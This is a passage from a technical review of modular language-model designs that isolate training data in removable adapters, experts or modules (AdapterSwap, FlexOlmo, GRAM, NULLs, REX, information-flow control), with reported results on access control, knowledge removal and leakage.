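To test the system, the team trained one adapter on each of 21 websites and treated each website as a separate access group. They measured perplexity on the second half of each document, given the first half. The table shows the results for four base models.

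| Base model | Correct adapter | Adapter chosen by the system | Correct adapter forbidden | Adapter retrained without the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma | 1.7 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

The model became much worse at completing the documents when it was barred from using the adapter or when the adapter was retrained without them. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on the whole dataset again. Adding new adapters also doesn't erase what existing ones have learned. The system's perplexity on the first month of news stayed the same after later months were added, whereas a model fine-tuned on one month after another got steadily worse on the first.

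The very low perplexities in the first two columns mainly reflect memorization, because each adapter was trained on its documents ten times before the test. They are good evidence that access control works, but they don't show whether an adapter makes the model better at a subject. The base models may also have been pretrained on some of the same websites, and removing an adapter cannot undo that.

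AdapterSwap is much worse at combining groups. It picked the correct adapter for 69 to 81 percent of the documents, and had it among its top three for at least 93 percent. But when it averaged the top two adapters, Gemma's perplexity rose from 3.1 to 588, and with the top three it reached 1,456. The increase was smaller for the other models, but all of them did worse with two adapters than with one. A doctor whose question depends on both appointment notes and billing records could therefore get a poor answer despite having access to both. FlexOlmo trains its experts against a common anchor to avoid this problem.

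### Shrinking an expert after training

In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tried to make FlexOlmo's experts smaller. They subtracted the public network's weights from each of the six publicly available experts, which left only the changes made by training on the owner's data. They then approximated those changes with two thin matrices, as in LoRA, using singular value decomposition. This standard technique finds the closest approximation for any chosen rank, which is the width of the matrices. An expert had 2.97 billion weights at rank 2,048 and 93 million at rank 64. Each compressed expert depends only on the public model and one owner's data, so isolation remains exact.

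The best version used a different rank for each expert, from 2,048 for mathematics down to 1 for news. It had 10.75 billion weights in total, compared with 33.27 billion for the full-sized experts and the public model. With four experts active, it averaged 47.2 over six groups of tests, and the full-sized version averaged 45.5.

Pirchert and colleagues' result is poor evidence that the small experts kept their specialist knowledge. A rank-1 expert has roughly 1.5 million weights, and it would be surprising if it held much of what a model can learn from 50 billion tokens of news. The six groups are general tests and do not include news writing, poetry or the dedicated coding tests, so a smaller expert could do better on them because it changes the public model less. Shi and colleagues' figures for the same six groups support this suspicion, with an average of 47.5 for the public model without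 experts and 52.2 for the complete FlexOlmo. The two teams' scores are not strictly comparable, partly because Pirchert and colleagues lacked the educational expert and did not tune the router. They also chose each rank using one of the six groups on which they reported results.

The mathematics expert was the only one that did worse when compressed, even at rank 2,048. The best rank was generally higher for tests of reasoning than for tests of knowledge. A developer should therefore choose the rank for each compartment separately, using questions about that compartment's contents. Compressing an expert saves memory but doesn't reduce training, because the owner has to train the full-sized expert first. Pirchert and colleagues suggest that owners could train small experts from the start, but did not test this.

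### What compartments cannot learn from each other

If two hospitals' notes use the same abbreviations, an ordinary model can learn them from both sets of notes, but separate experts must each learn them from their own hospital's notes. When a pattern is spread evenly over eight compartments, each expert is trained on only an eighth of the examples.

Howe and Wingate measured an extreme version of this loss inside a single model. They divided ordinary English web text into equal groups and gave each group its own copy of the vocabulary. The word "apple" in the first group became a different token from "apple" in the second, with no indication that they were the same word. The groups had identical statistics, so a model that linked the matching tokens could have learned from all the groups.

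A model with about 42 million weights needed five times as many training steps to reach a loss of 4.5 with eight groups of training data as with one. More training did not close the gap. For a model with about 15 million weights, the final loss was 3.93 with one group, 0.15 higher with two and 0.31 higher with four. A control experiment suggests that the groups competed for the model's capacity. When the second group contained random tokens instead of language, the model learned English as efficiently as it did from English alone.

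The team then added translation examples, in which the same passage appeared in two vocabularies. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but with two groups this did not improve their predictions on ordinary text. With eight groups it did, once translations made up a large enough share of the data. When matching words started with identical vectors, having separate vocabularies no longer made predictions worse. A shared solution was therefore possible, but training did not find it from a random start.

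These numbers don't measure the disadvantage of using FlexOlmo. Howe and Wingate trained small models, the largest with about a billion weights, and ran most experiments once. Their groups contained the same kind of text in deliberately incompatible vocabularies, while real compartments differ in content and share a vocabulary. FlexOlmo's experts also start from the same public model, which has already learned English. That resembles the experiment in which matching vectors removed the disadvantage, although a shared starting point can't help with knowledge that the public model lacks.

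In Howe and Wingate's experiments, all the groups also had to share the capacity of one set of weights. Each FlexOlmo expert has its own feed-forward weights, so adding a compartment doesn't take capacity from existing ones. However, several experts may store the same knowledge, and the system has grown from 7 billion weights to 37 billion.

Separation can also help when training on one kind of data would make a model worse at another. In another experiment, Howe and Wingate trained small models on facts about 15,000 invented people. A model trained only on biographies could complete 83.8 percent of the facts. Adding the same facts as questions and answers lowered this to 18.8 percent, but using a separate vocabulary for each format raised it to 51.5 percent. However, facts learned in one format were then almost completely unavailable in the other.

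Running several experts together recovers some of what separate training loses. In the four-dataset experiment, the public model scored 39.0 on AGIEval, a collection of questions from admission and other exams. The best single expert scored 40.7, and FlexOlmo, which combines the experts, scored 45.8. Combining the experts therefore improved the answers, even though none had learned from another's data. However, the experts could not have learned a pattern that appears only when two closed datasets are read together, such as a link between a hospital's notes and a drug company's trial results.

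The developer can reduce the loss by training the public model on open text about shared subjects, such as medical textbooks, so that the experts don't each have to learn the basics. If the hospital and the drug company both agree, the developer can train another expert on their combined data, subject to both owners' rules.

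## Building removable parts into a single training run

A hospital or a newspaper may insist on training its own expert, but a developer that holds all the data can train on all of it in one run. Training a separate model on filtered data for each access policy is the most reliable option, but a developer that wants to allow or forbid four subjects independently would need 2⁴ = 16 training runs. Since 2024, several teams have tried to get the same result from a single run.

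### How well filtering lasts

The main advantage of filtering is that it is hard to reverse. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added only after training. Filtering did not harm unrelated abilities, and it took less than 1 percent of the training compute.

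The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and no defence the team tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. So a developer that uses filtering to keep virology out of the weights also has to keep it out of any datastore the same users can search.

*DETER* (2026) removed medical documents from a web corpus, then used some of them during pretraining to suppress the model's learning of medicine. Fine-tuning restored the medical knowledge much more slowly than after filtering alone, and the suppression did limited damage to other abilities. This method could help limit dangerous knowledge, but it would not satisfy a licence that forbids training, because the restricted text affects every weight.

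As with Evo 2, filtering protects only against people who lack the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compared models with 3 billion weights, trained with and without viral proteins, on how well they ranked the effects of mutations. After the same fine-tuning on viral and other proteins, the filtered model's rank correlation on viral tests was still 0.063 lower than the unfiltered model's, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When the researchers trained the filtered model on the withheld proteins before that fine-tuning, there was no measurable gap.

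### Controlling which weights a passage changes

To update a model, a training program starts from the error in the model's prediction, called the loss, and works backwards through the layers. For each weight, it calculates a gradient, which shows how much a small change to that weight would reduce the loss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some gradients depending on the training text, so that the developer decides which parts of the network learn from each passage.

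If *a* is the output of a neuron, the program replaces it with

*a*′ = *m*·*a* + (1 − *m*)·stop(*a*).

Here stop(*a*) has the same value as *a*, but the program treats it as a constant when calculating gradients. The mask *m* is usually 1 or 0. Either way *a*′ equals *a*, so the mask doesn't change the prediction. When *m* is 0, no gradient passes back through that neuron, so the passage can't change the weights feeding into the neuron by that path.

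Cloud and colleagues make knowledge removable by adding spare neurons to a new model, steering what it learns from the unwanted text into them during training, and deleting those neurons at the end. A little fine-tuning on other text then repairs any damage. They tested this on a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories. The unwanted data was the fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. When only some of those stories were labelled, the method removed the knowledge better than filtering did.

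Gradient routing can work better than filtering because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In a larger model, they directed the learning for the word "California" to one position in the model's internal vectors. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position, although only "California" had been routed there. Once part of a network specializes in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to update the same part. Filtering has no such effect, so any document the filter misses trains the whole model.

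*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) blocks gradients at individual weights instead of at neurons. Stopping gradients at a neuron alters the gradients of everything before it, and still lets restricted text update some weights outside the removable part. Selective gradient masking, the paper's method, calculates all the gradients normally and then sets them to zero for the weights that the passage may not change. Text labelled as restricted runs through the whole model but updates only the removable part. Some ordinary text runs with that part switched off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. The remaining text, which may include restricted passages that nobody has found, updates the whole model.

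The team tested this by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only articles that Wikipedia's own classifier put under biology, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Among models with the same loss on general topics, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered model. It needed about 5 to 6 percent more compute to reach the same general ability.

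They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. The strictly filtered and masked models both took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one took 325. A fourth model took only 50 steps after being treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of unwanted text. The masked model may have resisted relearning partly because its general ability was slightly weaker. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss, the two relearned biology at the same rate in the later stages of fine-tuning.

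Labelling errors did less harm with this method than with filtering. In another test, the team tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model of 64 million weights and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, all of which are tiny by current standards.

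### A shared core with several modules

Selective gradient masking, as tested, gives two versions of a model, with and without one subject. Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each feed-forward network in the transformer becomes a large core network with a small module beside it for each restricted subject. For a token's vector *x*, the layer returns

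*y* = *C*(*x*) + Σ *m*ᵢ *M*ᵢ(*x*),

where *C* is the core network, *M*ᵢ is module *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike FlexOlmo, GRAM has no router to choose modules for each token. During training the label on the text determines which modules run, and afterwards the access policy does.

All the other weights, including the attention weights, belong to the shared core. The next table shows what each batch of text does.

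| Text in the batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core and, with probability *p*_cr, one module chosen at random | Every part that runs |
| A restricted subject | The core and that subject's module | The module always, and the core with probability *p*_as |

The developer chooses three settings. Auxiliary spread, *p*_as, is the chance that restricted text also updates the core. Core robustness, *p*_cr, is the chance that a module runs during training on general text, so the core learns to work whether modules are on or off. The auxiliary factor, *p*_af, sets how often training draws on each restricted subject, which lets the developer repeat a small dataset several times.

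If *p*_as and *p*_cr were both zero, the core would learn only from general text, and isolation would be exact as long as nothing else in training linked the core and the modules. Setting only *p*_as to zero is not enough, because a virology module that runs alongside the core on general text affects the prediction and therefore the core's gradients. Roland and colleagues set both values above zero in their main experiments, so GRAM provides approximate isolation.

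### Measuring what a model has lost

A rise in loss from 2.6 to 3.0 might be trivial for one subject and large for another. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size trained on all the data. They record the ordinary model's loss on each subject throughout training and find the point when it matched the tested model's loss.

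Suppose the ordinary model reaches a loss of 3.0 on virology papers at step 4,000 and finishes training at step 10,000 with a loss of 2.6. If another model has a loss of 3.0, its compute ratio is 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.4. A ratio of 1 means it matches the ordinary model, and a better model scores above 1. A ratio of 0.4 doesn't mean the model has 40 percent of the ordinary model's knowledge of virology, because much of the early progress on virology papers comes from learning English, which a model can do without seeing any virology.

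A second test checks whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped displaying it. The team fine-tunes a copy of the model on 512 passages from the removed subject, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes, stopping when the loss on unseen text no longer improves. They then recalculate the compute ratio. A large rise suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights. The test simulates an attacker with little data, and Roland and colleagues expect that more data would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

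The first test of GRAM used 2 million synthetic children's stories and a model of 26 million weights, with modules for four of the 48 story topics. One prompt described a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his house before dawn. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

On these stories, raising *p*_as from 0 to 1 lifted the compute ratio on topics the model was meant to keep from 0.88 to 1.04, because the core could learn from them too. It also lifted the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and to 0.97 after fine-tuning, so almost nothing was still isolated. With *p*_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but only 0.87 with a module on. With *p*_cr at 1, the core depended on the modules and scored 0.79 without them. Values in between gave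 about 0.93 with or without a module on.

*DEMix Layers*, which has no shared feed-forward network to serve as a core, scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on retained topics in the same comparison, because each of its experts has to learn basic English from its own small share of the data. GRAM, by contrast, handled up to 20 modules with little change in general ability, though removal became slightly less complete as each topic's share of the data shrank.

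### Results on dual-use subjects

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights. The general training data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The team set *p*_as to 0.5 and *p*_cr to 0.2, and made each module a tenth as wide as the core's feed-forward network.

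The experiments compared GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering involved training five models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one subject each. The LoRA method trained a core on general text only, froze it, and fine-tuned an adapter for each subject. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, further trained the ordinary model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The table gives compute ratios averaged over the five access policies.

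| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt looks best at first, but fine-tuning the model restores most of the missing knowledge. GRAM performs nearly as well as filtering with a fifth of the training compute, even though half of its restricted batches updated the core. GRAM's higher score on retained subjects is not clear evidence of an advantage, because it sampled the restricted text at three or four times that text's share of the data.

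LoRA did about as well as GRAM. Its core model was never trained on restricted text, so the isolation is exact if the labels are right. When each user needs only one restricted subject and the labels are good, LoRA adapters look like the better choice. Roland and colleagues caution that this test favours LoRA because it used small datasets and only a single pass over them.

The scores behind these averages also vary widely by subject. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. LoRA scored 0.72 on cybersecurity although its core was never trained on the restricted papers. Leakage from those papers can't explain that score, so the model must have learned much of what it needed from general code and computer science text. Removing cybersecurity knowledge more thoroughly would mean removing some of that text from the core's training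 data as well.

A module can be partly on. When the team multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, the model's ability in the module's subject rose smoothly with the number, while its general ability stayed the same. A developer could use this to give some users partial access to what the model can do in that subject.

### Larger models

The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training data for the larger models. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. Roland and colleagues give these compute ratios for the removed subjects:

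| Weights | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM's results stay close to those of filtering throughout, and both methods seem to work better as models grow. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while large models also learn details found only in the restricted papers.

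The improvement after fine-tuning is partly due to the test design, because the team always fine-tuned on half a million tokens per subject. That is about a fifth of the text on a subject that the smallest model would have been trained on, but only 0.2 percent for the largest. An attacker with a fixed amount of text faces a harder task with a larger model, but the figures don't show what would happen if the attacker's data grew too. The ratios also don't measure absolute ability. The larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, which matters if the concern is what a user could do with the model. The team trained only one model per method at 2 and at 5 billion weights.

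GRAM's result on virology, the retained subject, is misleading at 5 billion weights. Its ratio jumped to 1.51, from 1.02 at 2 billion. In the smaller runs, the training program mixed some gradients from general text into the modules' updates, which weakened them, and the team compensated by repeating the restricted text more often. For the largest run, they corrected the program but kept the extra repetition.

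### Combining modules and coping with missing labels

GRAM did clearly better than LoRA in two experiments. The first switched on all four modules at once, a combination that was never used in training. GRAM's scores fell from 0.99 to 0.95 on virology and from 0.96 to 0.90 on general text. With all four adapters on, LoRA's scores fell from 0.95 to 0.78 on virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 on general text. AdapterSwap had a similar problem when it averaged adapters. GRAM can therefore serve all 16 combinations of four subjects from one training run, with some loss of general ability. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better.

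The other experiment used models with 400 million weights and removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general, so their cores trained on the unlabelled restricted text. GRAM ran and updated the core and all the modules on unlabelled text. With every module off, its compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, while the other two stayed at about 0.85.

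Absorption probably explains the difference, although the team has not tested this directly. The labels were missing at random, so each module still saw typical examples of everything in its subject. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, so the module may never learn to absorb them. Roland and colleagues list such errors among questions for further work.

The researchers measured only loss, not whether a model could complete a dangerous task. They also didn't test models trained with GRAM after further training them to follow instructions, which normally changes all the weights and could strengthen or erode the separation. No one has shown that GRAM works at the scale of the best current models, where adding it to a training system would take considerable engineering. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, has not applied it to its production models.

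### A set of neurons for every source

A separate module for each subject is practical for 20 subjects, but not for millions of articles whose owners might each ask for removal. In Ghosal and colleagues' natively unlearnable models (NULLs), sources share neurons in different combinations. Each feed-forward layer has some neurons that are always active and a large pool that is mostly off. A source's name, such as an article's title, is the starting value for a random-number generator that picks which pool neurons run with that source. The same name always gives the same selection, so the developer doesn't have to store the selection.

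In their main experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 more, of which each article used 100.

Unlike GRAM, NULLs never block gradients. Each article updates the shared neurons as well as its own selection of pool neurons, but its particular facts still end up mainly in the selection. Suppose only one article gives the name of a village's first mayor. Each time the model trains on that article, the updates to both sets of neurons make the name more likely. Before the next pass, millions of other articles change the shared neurons and disturb what they had learned. A pool neuron runs for only one article in 80, so other articles disturb it much less and it learns the name first. Once the model predicts the name well, the error is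 small, so the shared neurons learn little more about the name and any trace of it in them fades. Facts that many articles repeat stay in the shared neurons because training keeps reinforcing them.

To test removal, the researchers replaced an article's selection with the one for the most similar other article. They measured recall by dividing the probability of the correct answer to a fill-in-the-blank question by the average probability of plausible wrong answers. The model recalled facts that appeared in several articles almost as well as before, but lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article. It still recalled the rest, but a model retrained without the article could predict those too, presumably by inferring them from related text. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged recall of shared facts about as quickly as they removed the target facts.

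Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with the books as one source among about 5,000 clusters of web pages. With the neurons for the books turned off, the model matched one trained without the books in both its loss on their text and its answers to questions about them. Given the opening of the first novel, it continued with text about a city council meeting. Prompts optimized to extract the books' text worked no better than they did on the model trained without the books, and fine-tuning on part of the books restored the rest no faster. A standard unlearning method failed within ten steps of the same fine-tuning.

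This control did not measurably reduce general ability. The model averaged 56.0 percent on four standard tests, compared with 55.5 for an ordinary model. But the isolation is approximate, because every article updates the shared neurons. When the researchers made the pool smaller, so that selections overlapped more, slightly more of each article's knowledge leaked into the shared neurons.

### Switching off and deleting are different

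The experiments switched an article off by not using its selection, which leaves all the weights in place, so anyone with the weights and the article's title could switch it on again. Ghosal and colleagues say that a developer can instead remove an article permanently by setting the weights of its neurons to zero. But other articles use those neurons too.

They don't report how much damage this would do, but their settings allow a rough calculation. Each article uses 100 of 8,000 neurons, or 1.25 percent of the pool, and the selections are independent. Two articles therefore share

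100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25

neurons on average, so deleting one article hardly affects any other. But a neuron escapes 50 deletions only if none of the 50 articles used it, and the share of the pool that is lost is

1 − (1 − 0.0125)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47.

Deleting 50 of the 6 million articles would remove 47 percent of the pool, and a typical remaining article would lose about 47 of its 100 neurons. It is unknown how much knowledge would be lost with them, because a fact may survive the loss of some neurons. A larger pool would slow the damage but make the model larger. The current design suits a developer that keeps the weights private and can stop using a selection. It is less suitable when a licence requires deletion or when the developer publishes the weights.

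A developer must also define the sources before training. If it treats each newspaper as one source, it can't later remove just one article. Ghosal and colleagues tested no model with more than a billion weights and have not shown how to fine-tune a model into an assistant while keeping its sources separate.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

All these methods require a new pretraining run. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from an existing mixture-of-experts model and try to move dangerous knowledge into new experts that the developer can remove. Their method, REX, has three stages:

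1. They add eight experts to each layer. These are copies of the existing experts that the router picks much more often for dangerous text than for general text. They then scale down the originals to weaken what those hold.
2. They continue training on both kinds of text. Dangerous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the original ones and can't use the new ones. The router learns from both, with extra penalties that steer dangerous text towards the new experts.
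3. They remove the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to what is left.

They tested the result on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on biology relevant to weapons, where guessing scores 25 percent. The table shows how Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, scored on this exam and on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. The last three rows show scores after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

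| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| REX, new experts attached | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| REX, new experts removed, before RMU | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| REX, new experts removed, after RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 82.4 |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, which then come off | 42.8 | 78.7 |
| REX, fine-tuned after removing the new experts | 63.0 | 79.4 |
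| RMU alone, fine-tuned | 78.3 | 82.0 |

One model can thus serve authorized users with the new experts and everyone else without them. However, removing the experts lowered the score only to 62.9, so a good deal of the knowledge was still in the original weights, and RMU hid much of it.

The score of 42.8 after fine-tuning, which Jin and colleagues emphasize, applies to a developer that fine-tunes the model with the new experts attached and removes them before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the row with 63.0 is closer to their situation. That is still well below the 78.3 for RMU alone. The instructions contained no life-science material, so an attacker who fine-tuned on virology papers would probably recover more.

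Results also varied between models. Under the more favourable procedure, the score of Intern-S2, another of the three models tested, rose from 29.6 to 55.0 after fine-tuning. The method also removed some legitimate biology knowledge. On the MMLU subjects closest to the dangerous material, such as medicine and genetics, Intern-S2 scored 68.2 percent after REX, compared with 85.8 percent after the same RMU clean-up without the new experts.

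REX is of little help when the licence for an archive expires or a patient's records must be removed. It leaves the attention weights and several other shared parts unchanged, and these parts were trained on the archive or the records during pretraining.

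## Serving each user only from permitted compartments

Suppose a developer has trained a separate module on each of two clients' private code, and an engineer at the first client asks for help with a function. The engineer's access policy allows the answer to use the first client's code but forbids any dependence on the second client's. Separate modules alone don't ensure this, because the system also chooses modules and combines their outputs, and either step can carry information from one compartment to another.

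### Non-interference

*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the definition of non-interference from computer security. A program satisfies non-interference if its public results stay the same whatever secret values the computer holds. A machine learning system satisfies it if replacing all the text the engineer may not use with anything else, then retraining the whole system, would not change the probability of any answer to any question.

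Formally, let the training data be *D* = {*d*₁, …, *d*ₘ}, with one *d* for each compartment, and let the access policy *a* be the set of compartments the user may draw on. Write *f*_D(*a*, *x*) for the probabilities that a system trained on *D* gives to all possible answers to request *x*. Non-interference requires that for every *x* and every pair of datasets *D* and *D*′,

if *d*ⱼ = *d*′ⱼ for every *j* in *a*, then *f*_D(*a*, *x*) = *f*_D′(*a*, *x*).

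The definition compares probabilities because a single answer might not reveal a leak. If the second client's code raises the probability of a function name from 1 to 5 percent, most answers will look the same, but an engineer who asks a hundred times will notice. The definition also covers where an answer stops, so the answer's length can't leak anything either. For the comparison to be fair, both training runs must use the same random choices, such as the order of the documents.

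Non-interference amounts to exact isolation under every access policy, covering the router and the method of combining modules as well as the modules themselves. It doesn't stop a user from inferring restricted facts from permitted ones. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) proves that no system can prevent this kind of inference. For example, if job titles largely determine salaries, anyone who is allowed to see the titles can estimate the salaries.

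### One module per compartment

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to fine-tune a separate model for each access policy, using only the permitted data. But each of *m* compartments can be in or out of a policy, so there are 2ᵐ possible policies. With 50 compartments, that is about 10¹⁵ models. Fine-tuning one model per compartment requires only 50 models, but a user with access to several compartments can then use only one of them at a time.

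Tiwari and colleagues also train only *m* pieces, but combine them when a request arrives. They freeze a model pretrained on public data and train a separate module, which they call an expert, on each compartment. In the final system, each expert is an adapter, a few small layers inserted before every feed-forward network. They also tried retraining the feed-forward networks, half of the model's layers, or the whole model. Retraining the whole model was at most 0.1 percent better than using adapters, which had the fewest weights to train.

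For each request, a router picks the *k* most useful modules among those the user may draw on. There are three versions:

- If the user states which compartment the request concerns, the router looks it up in a table that shows how well each module predicts text from each compartment. It ignores the modules the user may not use and picks the best of the rest. If the user names a forbidden compartment, the system returns an error.
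- If the user names no compartment, the router turns part of the user's text into a vector and compares it with a stored vector for each permitted compartment. It adds a bonus for compartments with more training data, because their modules are usually better trained. The bonus depends on a compartment's share of the permitted data, since its share of all the data would reveal something about the size of the forbidden compartments.
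- To search faster, the developer can sort similar compartments into clusters in advance. The router finds the closest cluster and then compares the text only with permitted compartments inside it.

The last version seems to fall slightly short of the definition because the developer forms the clusters using all compartments, even though the system recalculates each cluster's centre from only the permitted ones. Changing a forbidden compartment could therefore change which permitted ones are grouped together, and so which modules the router considers, though the effect would be tiny. A developer who needs a strict guarantee can instead compare the text with every permitted compartment, which causes no noticeable delay with up to tens of thousands of compartments.

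The system then combines the chosen modules in one of two ways. It can run them all and average their predictions, giving more weight to modules that better predicted the preceding text. If module *A* gave the engineer's existing code four times the probability that module *B* did, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If *A* then gives the next token a probability of 0.5 and *B* gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. Alternatively, the system can average the modules' parameters into a single module and run that once, which takes less computation. Both methods use only information from permitted compartments.

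### What the modules gained and cost

The team tested GPT-2, an early language model, on a year of comments from 50 subreddits (Reddit's discussion groups), treating each subreddit as a compartment. They also tested OPT, another language model, on 79 code repositories in five programming languages. They compared the system with two baselines, the first being the pretrained model, which is secure because it has seen none of the restricted data. The second was a model fine-tuned on all the compartments together, which shows what the data can contribute without access control.

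For the Reddit data, the team sampled 500 access policies. With access to one compartment, perplexity was on average 11.5 percent lower than the pretrained model's. With access to all 50, it was 38 percent lower, compared with 48 percent for the insecure model fine-tuned on everything. On code, access to all the compartments lowered perplexity by 44 to 62 percent, depending on the language, compared with about 75 percent for the insecure model. So even users with access to every compartment get a somewhat weaker model, because its parts were trained separately.

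The improvement was only slightly smaller when the policy excluded the subreddit that the test text came from, as long as many others were accessible. This is probably because any of the modules can learn how people write on Reddit. If so, the perplexity figures partly measure style and don't show how well a user could get answers about facts found in only one compartment.

Averaging the modules' predictions worked better than averaging their weights; averaging weights lowered perplexity on Reddit by at most 29 percent. When all 50 modules were permitted, running all of them gave worse results than choosing a few, even when the system gave the relevant ones more influence.

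The largest delay reported was 1.9 percent. With 10,000 compartments, a larger version of GPT-2 took 10.6 seconds to produce 500 tokens, compared with 10.4 seconds for the same model without modules. However, the system ran three modules at once on three graphics cards, so it used three times as much hardware.

In the accuracy tests, the router by default read 10,000 tokens before choosing modules, but in the speed tests it read only 100. Tiwari and colleagues found that 128 tokens were enough to identify many of the subreddits, but a few needed as many as 8,000. A short question may therefore go to the wrong modules unless the user names the compartment. This would make the answer worse but wouldn't leak anything, because the router chooses only from permitted modules.

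### How a router can leak

If one router is trained on all the data, as in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, its weights depend on the forbidden data even when the forbidden experts are blocked.

A router trained on all the data can leak information from a restricted compartment even when the system blocks the expert trained on that compartment. Suppose a company is secretly planning to buy a rival, under the code name Heron. The name appears in confidential memos about the deal, so during training the router learns to send it to experts that handle financial text. When an employee without access to the memos asks about Heron, the system blocks the expert trained on them, but the router sends the question to a permitted expert on finance. The answer is about share prices when it might otherwise have been about birds, so the employee learns something about the project. Tiwari and colleagues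 avoid this by never training a router on the combined data.

### Differential privacy

Another way to limit leaks is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. If *S* and *S*′ are datasets that differ in one record, the training method *M* must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*S*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*S*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

for every set of outcomes *O*. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

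Tiwari and colleagues point out that this limit applies to every user equally, so an engineer who is allowed to see a repository gets no more benefit from it than one who isn't. Non-interference gives the full benefit, but only to engineers with access. Differential privacy also always allows some leakage, and its protection weakens for groups of related records, because ε grows in proportion to the size of the group. If ε is 8 for one comment, it is 24,000 for a compartment of 3,000 comments, which is practically no protection. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning GPT-2 with an ε of 8 for single records already reduced accuracy by 1 to 40 percent.

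Differential privacy suits cases where each of a million people is a separate source, because training a million modules would be too expensive. The two methods can also be combined, and Shi and colleagues note that each data owner in FlexOlmo can train its expert with differential privacy. A hospital could then deny outsiders access to its expert and also make it harder for its own staff to extract a patient's record from it.

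Tiwari and colleagues suggest a weaker version of non-interference but have not built a system that uses it. Under this version, the forbidden data could change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε. With ε at 0.1, a probability could rise by at most about 10.5 percent of its value.

### Applying the definition to FlexOlmo and GRAM

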